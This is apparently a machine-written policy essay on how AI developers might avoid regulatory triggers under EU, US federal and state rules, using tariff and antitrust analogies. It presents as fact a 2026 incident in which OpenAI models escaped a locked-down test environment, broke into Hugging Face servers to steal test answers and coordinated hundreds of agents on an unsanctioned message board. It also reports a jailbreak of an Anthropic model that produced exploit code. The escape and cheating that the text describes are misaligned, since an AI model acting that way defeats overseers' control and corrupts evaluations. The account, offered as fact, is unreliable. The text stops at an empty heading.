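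Under Article 52, a provider that uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Under the 2025 guidelines, the provider can support its case with benchmark results, including forecasts if training hasn't finished.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under Annex XIII, it should consider the model's benchmark results, autonomy, size, the tools it can use, and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Because reach isn't an ability, a provider of a popular but unremarkable model can't be sure that weak test results will prevent designation. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

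### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials.

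The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get the model, and can help choose those partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says that an earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, and that the White House pulled that draft on May 21 after the president worried about competition with China.

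The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the covered models as general-purpose ones that match or exceed today's most advanced, which is close to the EU's definition. The order is narrower than this description because its benchmark concerns only hacking. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at finding software flaws would presumably not be covered.

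The benchmark and its threshold are classified, and the White House hasn't released the framework, although it is unclassified. On August 3 an official told reporters that the framework was finished, adding that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes that remark. The nonprofit filed the complaint on September 1 to obtain the framework's text, the list of participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified threshold. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on October 13.

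Classifying the threshold makes some sense as a defense against evasion. If the NSA published its hacking tasks and the passing score, a developer could weaken its model just enough to fall below it, much as Nvidia slowed its chips. But the order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that submits several models may learn roughly where the threshold is.

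Nobody outside the NSA can check whether it treats two similar models alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, because these centers don't depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of developers such as OpenAI.

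None of these arguments applies to the unclassified framework. Publishing it would let companies see what they are agreeing to and seems unlikely to help anyone get around the benchmark.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, and seven weeks before the benchmark was due, the government restricted two models without it.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that controls chip exports, directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend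 access* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Protect Democracy says this happened within ninety minutes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it repeated the exercise with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including its lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5.

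That comparison comes from the company that wanted the controls lifted. If it is right, the Amazon report showed a gap in the safeguards but not that anything dangerous had come through it. An official might reply that there are probably other gaps, and that the safeguards protect a model Anthropic describes as better at hacking than any other. That worry is fair, but the way to settle it is to test how far the bypass goes, and Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specifics.

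The controls applied to both names the model was sold under. Greenberg Traurig warned customers not to assume that only products called "Mythos" were affected, and advised them to check model names, aliases and automatic routing for either one. The BIS directive treated the safeguards as the problem, and the resolution also depended on them. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's safeguards now also block more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. BIS lifted the controls on June 30, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

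### Whether the framework is voluntary

On paper, participation is voluntary. Under Section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order provides no penalty for staying out, although a company that does so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. Arnold & Porter similarly notes that the order doesn't specify the consequences of staying out, and that agencies could add incentives to participate.

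The Center for American Progress thinks the framework is voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is that on June 26, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and wrote that the government had requested this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reported the request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release.

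The think tank also overstates the case when it calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order. Section 3(c) only declines to create a licensing power. It doesn't remove any existing power, and BIS acted under existing export law. A lawyer for the administration could plausibly argue that the framework is voluntary and that the controls had nothing to do with it.

But a developer deciding whether to submit its next model will consider both. Developers are legally free to decline, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major ones do. A company with customers abroad that had watched Anthropic lose its newest models in an evening would probably hesitate to decline. That makes the framework harder to avoid than its text suggests, but the pressure to take part has little to do with the benchmark and depends heavily on the discretion of whoever holds office.

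Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as a review of models "that don't release their code to the public". If that is accurate, a developer could avoid review by publishing its model for anyone to download, which would be odd because nobody can recall a model once people have copies of it. Without its text, it is impossible to say whether the framework works this way.

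### California and the developer's own categories

California's SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers it covers. Those with revenue above a set level must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Each company therefore drafts the categories, tests its model against them and decides where the model belongs. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them.

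GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how a developer goes from tests to a classification. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a few kinds of dangerous ability, including biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels of danger, High and Critical. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, as it had other recent models, and found that it didn't reach High in self-improvement. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as High anyway, the first time it had done so in that domain, and activated the safeguards that go with the rating.

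OpenAI activated most of the protections, but The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that it had left out those against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by acting deceptively or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it needed those protections only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report.

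OpenAI announced the model and explained what its rule meant in the same document, and that explanation exempted the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. It also lacked definitive evidence about hacking ability, but there it assumed that the model was dangerous, while on autonomy it concluded that the model wasn't. Both choices may have been reasonable, but only the conclusion about autonomy removed a duty.

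This reinterpretation is unusual because OpenAI was interpreting its own words. When manufacturers argued in 2010 that a motor of more than 1 horsepower wasn't "small", they were interpreting a rule that Congress had written, and a court could weigh their reading against the government's. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. According to Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, the law at minimum requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it. A developer that wanted to reduce its legal risk might write a vaguer plan, since a precise promise is easier to break.

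The California attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Violations could cost a company millions of dollars.

The argument came back in July with much higher stakes. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a locked-down test environment, and had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, asked whether this put the models at the Critical level, where OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Johnston both thought it looked that way. But Johnston noted that one part of the definition requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels",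 and it wasn't clear that the ones used against Hugging Face would satisfy that. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly.

Nolan describes the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, and OpenAI chose those categories itself. But since January 2026, California law has required OpenAI to comply with whatever it has published. A phrase that a company wrote itself, such as "all severity levels", can therefore determine whether it has to stop work on its best model.

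### Names and release stages

Before SB 53, companies' commitments to publish safety information were voluntary, and whether the public got any could depend on what a company called its model. Two cases from spring 2025 show this.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one. The claim had some basis, since OpenAI released a stronger reasoning model, o3, two days later with a full card. But by OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6 percent of the problems in a standard coding test, compared with 33.2 percent for GPT-4o, which had received a card.

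A few weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model while calling it the company's most intelligent. It did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, with the release. A Google executive told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental, and that the card would come when the model was generally available. The card appeared about three weeks after the release, when many people were already using the model.

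Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models more powerful than the leading ones of that time. The promise made no exception for models labeled "frontier" or "experimental," but there was no one to enforce it.

SB 53 would make both labels less useful. California now defines "frontier model" by training compute, so OpenAI's opinion of whether GPT-4.1 is at the frontier wouldn't matter. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute the model took, though, so it might still fall outside the law. Google's "experimental" label would have a slightly better chance of avoiding the law's reporting requirement. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, but giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. A company could argue that an experimental release serves this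 purpose, which would be plausible for a test with a few hundred invited users but weak for a model in a free app.

### Models that stay in-house

A developer can avoid release labels altogether by not releasing the model. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) examines this case because OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role." She argues that companies can't assume the EU's AI Act exempts models they use only internally, and that this is especially important for AI systems that help build their successors, since that work usually happens in-house.

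The Act has provisions that support each side. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI would presumably say that this covers a model taking a cybersecurity test. But Recital 97 excuses a model in purely internal use only if the use isn't essential to a product or service that the company offers others and doesn't affect people's rights. An in-house model that writes much of the code for a company's products could fail the first condition, and one that screens the company's job applicants in Europe would fail the second.

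It is less clear whether an accidental break-in counts as affecting people's rights. The recital seems to be written for ordinary business use, not for a model that escapes from its test environment. Recitals only help to interpret the articles, so a court might give more weight to the exclusion for testing. That exclusion probably covers a model in its first weeks of evaluation, but applying it becomes harder to defend after the company's engineers have relied on the model for six months.

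In-house models cause a second problem for the EU, which defines high-impact capabilities as those that match the most advanced models on record. If developers keep their strongest models in-house and nobody outside learns what those models can do, the standard will be based on weaker public models.

In the United States, SB 53 makes large developers assess the risks of using their models internally. Executive Order 14409 does less to cover internal use. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still in development, but the government's 30 days of access come before a planned release to partners, so the government never gets that access to a model with no planned release. The June directive to Anthropic reached further into a company's internal use than either measure, because it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

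### The reward for not looking

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability tests reward developers for not finding out what their models can do. This has some support by analogy from New York's hiring law, under which some employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. But the strength of the incentive depends on what the law assumes about untested models, which varies.

| Rule | What a developer gains by not testing |
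|---|---|
| EU, model above 10^25 operations | Nothing. The model is covered unless the provider shows that it falls short of the most advanced ones |
| EU, model below 10^25 operations | Possibly a lot, because the Commission has to find out for itself |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not much if the NSA runs its own tests, but the developer can decline to submit the model before release |
| SB 53 | It may avoid safeguards that its own framework ties to a finding, but it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments |

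In the first row, the EU's presumption reverses the incentive. A provider that wants its large model out of the category must produce evidence that the model is weak, so it has a strong reason to test. It also has a reason to test badly, and could give the model few attempts and no tools, then submit the poor scores. Under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and that threat would keep the provider honest.

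Developers also have commercial reasons to test for dangerous capabilities. Customers pay for models that find and fix software flaws, and a model that can fix them can usually exploit them. OpenAI would have measured how well GPT-5.3-Codex codes anyway. The objection is stronger for abilities that customers don't pay for, such as help with making a pathogen, where a bad result brings the developer only duties and bad publicity.

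OpenAI accepted a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex without proof, which is the reverse of what Ball and Ramakrishnan would predict. But it benefited from the lack of a definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nothing suggests that OpenAI deliberately avoided building a better test, and it had no need to, because its framework didn't require it to show that the model lacked autonomy. If the framework had required the protections until a test ruled autonomy out, OpenAI would have had a reason to develop that test quickly.

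Outside testing answers the objection more directly, because it produces results whether or not the developer wanted them. The UK AI Security Institute does this testing with leading developers before they release their models. Levi and colleagues describe the arrangement as currently voluntary.

In the United States, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the testing.

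Both arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation. A tester who wants a closed model with its safeguards off generally has to get it from the developer, and a developer that expected a bad result could stop providing it. The public may also hear of the results only from the developer. For example, Commerce Department researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes, and Anthropic reported their verdict, "extraordinarily strong".

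Even extensive testing by several parties can miss ways around a model's safeguards. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, the UK institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Within three days of the launch, the government learned of the bypass found by Amazon researchers. The bypass was narrow and perhaps harmless, but no one had reported it earlier.

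A model can also distort its own test results. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the models' scores would have been worthless if they had obtained the answers, but the way they went about it revealed more about their abilities than the test was likely to. OpenAI invited two independent evaluation organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's summary, they used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and found that some 700 had joined the attack. Such evidence is much harder to explain away than a benchmark score, but a regulator can't plan to rely on it because it exists only after something has gone wrong.

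### Taking the ability out

A developer that doesn't want its model to count as dangerous can make it less dangerous, for example by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data.

This would change the model itself, unlike calling it "experimental", but it might not make the model much safer. A good part of a model's hacking skill probably comes from being good at software in general, and a developer couldn't remove that without ruining the product. If the model had scored just above a legal limit, a small drop in its score would take it out of the regulated category while leaving most of the danger in place.

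The method makes most sense for a developer that publishes its models for anyone to download. Anthropic can add a classifier to Fable 5 because every request passes through servers that it or its cloud partners control. People who download a model can run it on their own machines and remove any filter that came with it, so changing what the model learned is one of the few protections that still works on a downloaded copy. That protection may not last, because someone with a collection of hacking material could train some of the missing skill back in, and the developer's pre-release tests wouldn't show the change.

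## Rules aimed at the company, and rules against avoidance

A developer can produce a model that falls outside a rule by distilling it from a larger one or by leaving hacking material out of the training data, but the company keeps much the same staff and budget. Some proposals therefore attach the duties to the developer, so that changing the model does not remove them. Others keep the existing triggers but let a regulator or court disregard the label.

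### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for such a law. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research would have to aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Including foreseeable aims would stop a developer from avoiding the law by describing a very capable general model as a coding tool. The $1 billion threshold is an illustration, and legislators could instead count only spending on computing power.

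One of their reasons is that frontier companies change more slowly than the models do. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released alongside the larger o1. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A spending trigger would impose the duties on OpenAI whatever it built, so the size of o1-mini wouldn't matter.

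Some dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks and insurers, which US law regulates largely as firms because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, are approved one at a time, and a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

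A law that covers the developer also doesn't need to define a "new" model. It could require the company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or offering. Whether the company called an update version 5 or version 4.9 would make no legal difference.

None of this helps with hiring software or companion chatbots. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and their trigger would rarely cover a company that sells CV-ranking software.

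### Revenue, spending and compute

The three state laws on frontier models apply a test based on the model first, then one based on the company. Their heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, whether or not any of it came from AI. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but SB 53 provides civil penalties only for large ones.

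New York's amended RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts revenue the same way. So does the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley explains that New York's original version instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing, including over $5 million on one frontier model. The amendment brought New York into line with California, but it also lightened the duties of start-ups that have raised billions from investors and have nothing to sell yet.

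In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a federal law that would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. The law's duties would apply to models the developer uses only internally as well as to those it releases.

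The tests give different answers for some developers. These four are hypothetical.

| Developer | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | State laws | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up without revenue that spends $2 billion, mostly on training, and has a model above 10^26 | Covered | Light duties only | Covered |
| Company with $5 billion in revenue that spends $1.5 billion on research and keeps every model below 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
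| Retailer with $20 billion in revenue that spends $300 million training one model above 10^26 | Not covered | Full duties | Covered |
| Small firm that spends $30 million distilling other companies' models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The company in the second row is the best argument for a trigger based only on spending. The state laws and ARI's blueprint apply only to developers that meet a money threshold and have a model above 10^26 operations, so a rich developer can escape by avoiding either condition. The first US chip limits also set two conditions, so Nvidia could escape them by cutting only the link speed. But a spending-only trigger would cover the company in the second row even if all its models were harmless.

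Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss combined triggers, and think one could be a sensible intermediate step if the resulting duties apply to the whole company. SB 53 partly meets that condition. It requires large developers to publish a framework, but the framework covers only their frontier models, so it probably wouldn't cover o1-mini.

### How a company could get under the line

The obvious way to avoid a $1 billion spending threshold is to divide the research among several companies so that none of them reaches it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and reply that other areas of law already deal with it. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners when the owners abuse the separation. Labor law can treat closely linked firms as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the problem would be even easier to handle in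 AI, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier (they counted five to ten in the United States in 2025) and a sham division would be easy to spot.

The state laws include this protection in the definition. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary.

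A real spin-off is harder for these laws to cover. Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue moves its laboratory into a new firm, keeps 40 percent of the shares, and signs a contract to buy most of what the laboratory makes. Neither SB 53 nor the New York text defines "control", so lawyers could dispute whether the stake and the contract amount to it. If they don't, the parent's revenue doesn't count, and the new firm, with no revenue from the previous year, isn't a large developer even if it has just trained the most capable model in the world.

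SB 53 also adds up affiliates' revenue but not their computing, so the gap for a model that two companies train in turn is open to sister companies too. If each sister put 6 × 10^25 operations into the same model, the model would be over the threshold, but on a literal reading neither sister would be a frontier developer. New York's text addresses this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase missing from California's definitions. But SB 53 tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a judge would probably apply that instruction to two sisters taking turns.

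New York also makes the sale of a model more visible. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years, after a material change, or when the model changes owners. A sale to a smaller firm could still reduce the duties, but the state should learn of the sale.

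A spending trigger is also open to disputes about accounting. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips, writes off the cost over five years, and pays $300 million a year in salaries. Its accounts show $900 million a year, just under the threshold in the Carnegie sample. If the law counts cash, the developer spent $3.3 billion in the first year but only $300 million in the second, so its coverage would lapse in the third. A cloud company that has invested in a developer could also sell it $150 million of computing for $90 million, which could keep the developer's recorded spending under ARI's $100 million threshold. The law would have to specify an accounting method and value discounted computing at its market price.

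These problems are similar to the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise against compute thresholds, and their own spending trigger doesn't remove them. It does move them into an area where auditors already work. The problems would also affect few companies if the biggest developers spend far more than the threshold, since no bookkeeping choice would then get those developers below it.

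### Cheap developers

The small firm in the last row of the table is the worst problem for a company trigger. It spends little because someone else has already paid for the expensive part of the work, so it can stay under the trigger without evading anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find this objection more concerning than accounting tricks. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, covering the largest developers wouldn't be enough. They say they have no "very good answer". A second company-based regime might work if the dangerous models came from a manageable number of firms, but they doubt that this would last. Strict rules on who may possess or use capable models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier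 models. Even then, they argue, the leading developers would need their own rules, because the newest dangers would appear at those companies.

New York's original law treated some distilled models as frontier models. According to A&O Shearman, it covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but only if the developer also met the $100 million spending test. The rule would have stopped a large developer from escaping through a small model, but it would have missed a firm that spent $30 million distilling other developers' models.

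To cover that firm, a legislature needs a trigger based on what the firm's models can do, which is difficult to test. ARI moves in that direction by asking the regulator to adopt a workable capability-based definition "in time". But ARI's spending condition would still exclude the small firm unless Congress changed that too.

### Apple's three Safaris

The EU has already dealt with a large company that argued that one of its products should count as several. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses depend on to reach customers. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The company must also be very large, for example with a market value of at least €75 billion.

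In 2023 Apple argued that Safari was three web browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs. According to the European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), Apple said it had designed each version for a particular device and that people browsed differently on each. The iPad and Mac versions had a sidebar that the iPhone version lacked. Apple made a similar argument about its app stores, which it counted as five.

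Apple accepted that Safari on iPhones met the thresholds by itself, so its argument would have exempted only the iPad and Mac versions. This was reinterpretation, because Apple read the rule in a way that counted one product as three, without splitting up the product to avoid it.

The Commission rejected the argument because the test in the DMA's annex is what people use a service for. On every device, people use Safari to reach and interact with websites. The main controls were much the same, and bookmarks and passwords carried over between devices. Apple also advertised "Same Safari. Different device" on its website.

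A separate clause of the DMA, Article 13(1), prohibits a company from avoiding designation by dividing up a service to get around the thresholds, whether through contracts, technical changes or any other means. This is an *anti-circumvention rule*, which lets a regulator disregard an arrangement chosen to avoid the law. The Commission described the clause in its decision but didn't rely on it for Safari. The purpose test was easier to apply, since the Commission could decide that Safari was one browser without showing why Apple had counted three.

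After an investigation, the European Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the thresholds. It investigated iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, separately and added it to Apple's list in April 2024. Together, the purpose test and this power leave little to gain from splitting a service, though iPadOS had no gatekeeper duties during the months the investigation took.

AI laws have only partial rules against avoidance. The EU's AI Act has no general clause like Article 13(1), but it provides fines for a provider that misclassifies a system to get around the high-risk rules, and the Commission's draft guidelines would treat components that jointly shape a decision as one system. In the states, the affiliate definitions and New York's "acting in concert" language partly serve the same purpose. China's companion rules apply based on behavior, so a tutor loses its exclusion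 if it offers sustained emotional interaction, whatever its maker intended.

### Ford's disposable seats

Courts sometimes do the same thing without a special clause. Under the tax doctrine of *substance over form*, a court taxes an arrangement according to what it really is. If a parent company "lends" money to its subsidiary and neither expects repayment, a court can treat the loan as an investment. Customs law is more tolerant. Officials classify goods in the condition in which they arrive, so importers may lawfully design goods to qualify for a lower duty, a practice known as tariff engineering.

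Ford tested the limits of that rule with a van called the Transit Connect, which it built in Turkey. The US duty was 25 percent on vehicles for carrying goods and 2.5 percent on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", a difference of $4,500 on a $20,000 van. Ford imported all its Transit Connects with a second row of seats. While some were still in the port, workers unbolted the seats and seat belts, put a steel panel over the footwell and laid down a cargo mat. Customers received a two-seat cargo van, and the removed seats were recycled or thrown away.

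According to the Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), Ford had cut the cost of those seats by removing the headrests and most of the wires that supported the passenger's back, and by using a cheaper fabric. It ran no consumer tests on them. Before building the vans in question, it had already contracted for the removal of every second-row seat. It even considered holding some windows in place with tape so that workers could take them out more easily.

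The trade court sided with Ford in 2017. It found that a cheap seat was still a seat, that its removal after import was irrelevant, and that this was legitimate tariff engineering. The appeals court reversed in June 2019, calling the seats a "sham". It accepted that much of the van's structure suggested a passenger vehicle, including a chassis shared with the Ford Focus. But it read "designed" as referring to the maker's intent, so it also considered the reasons for the design. Ford advertised the van for cargo, and its own market research found that the van had little appeal for personal use.

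People often cite the case as an example of substance over form, but the court reached its decision by interpreting two words in the tariff. It did not decide the government's other argument, that the seats were a "disguise or artifice". The same seats might have worked if the tariff had depended only on whether a vehicle had a second row.

For AI, that makes the wording of the trigger very important. A regulator can use Ford's approach where the law refers to purpose or design, as the EU's high-risk list does and as the chip rules do with the phrase "designed or marketed". A threshold of 10^26 operations gives a court much less to interpret. If a developer stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, its reasons are irrelevant unless the legislature adds a clause that makes them relevant.

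An anti-avoidance clause would work unevenly. Seats that a company pays to install and then pays to scrap have no purpose except to reduce a duty, and two sister companies taking turns to train a model would look almost as bad. But developers distill models to make them faster and cheaper, so a regulator who had to prove that a developer did it to avoid a threshold would usually lose. Without that requirement, the clause would catch the many developers who distilled for ordinary reasons, and lawmakers might as well regulate distillation directly.

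This flexibility also burdens honest companies. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. The Chamber, a business lobby, and the National Association of Manufacturers had argued that the ruling upset settled principles of classification and left companies uncertain about their duties. They had a point, because an importer can measure a van, but under the Ford ruling it may also have to predict how a court will read its brochures and engineering memos. Ford itself won in one court and lost in the next, though the facts were undisputed.

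### Making the company prove its case

A *presumption* puts the burden of that uncertainty on the company. Once the company meets a simple condition, the law treats it as covered until it shows otherwise. Under the DMA, a company above the thresholds has to produce the evidence, and its arguments must relate directly to the size criteria, so the Commission disregards claims that the service makes the market more efficient. The Commission has 45 working days after receiving complete information to designate the company or reject weak arguments, but it can open a longer investigation if the arguments are strong.

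Companies sometimes avoid designation. The European Commission's *Commission finds Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) gives reasons including the low usage of Apple Maps in the EU and the very small scale of Apple Ads in online advertising. The Commission also reported that in 2025 several services met the thresholds without being important gateways, and that one service came off the list for the first time after falling below them.

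The EU's compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, and US chip rules presume that an advanced chip from a factory is for data centers. American hiring laws could use a similar presumption. An employer whose software ranks applicants would count as relying on the ranking unless its records showed that recruiters opened applications from the whole list. This would put the burden of proof on the employer, which holds the evidence. New York City's law does not do this. But an employer that ignores the ranking would have to keep records to prove it, and a small firm might find it cheaper to switch the feature off.

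A *public register* is a milder measure that lets a company keep its exemption but requires it to claim the exemption publicly. The EU's database will work this way for companies that claim the minor-task exemption, but a company that says its system falls outside the category altogether will not appear in it.

New York City could fix that for hiring by asking every employer that uses scoring software to file a sentence on whether Local Law 144 applies and why. Consumer Reports had to email employers to get even 26 answers. An investigator could compare employers that bought the same ranker and gave opposite answers, though the filings alone wouldn't prove anything. Thousands of employers would have to fill out another form, and the forms would go to an agency that has struggled to check 32 audits properly.

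### Who can move the line

Fixed definitions go out of date, so some laws let a regulator change them or apply them to a particular product. In the EU, national authorities can reclassify a system under Article 80, and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold or adjust the threshold.

California left that power with its legislature, but SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, in its yearly recommendations, to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability test does badly on all three, so the department is likely to favor compute and revenue even if they become worse measures of danger. New York's new office will also report any changes it recommends, starting in January 2028.

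An earlier California plan would have given the regulator more power. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047 describes committee amendments that would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Such a body could respond to a new training method within months, without waiting for new legislation. It could also bring a company under the law halfway through a training run, or raise the threshold in response to lobbying.

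In June the federal government used its broad discretion to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, in a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics. ARI's blueprint tries to preserve some of the government's ability to act quickly while limiting its power. Officials could halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe and imminent harm. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, and the regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

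## What evasion costs under each kind of rule

Many companies will never need an anti-avoidance clause aimed at them, because getting around the law would cost them more than obeying it. A simple comparison shows when it wouldn't. Evasion pays when

S > C + V + p × F,

where S is the compliance cost that the company saves, C is the cost of making the change, V is the value the product loses, p is the chance of detection and F is the fine. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a catalog of legal ways around the EU's AI Act, apply a similar test. They include a maneuver only if it keeps to the letter of the law, defeats its intent and makes economic sense for the company.

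### The terms of the condition

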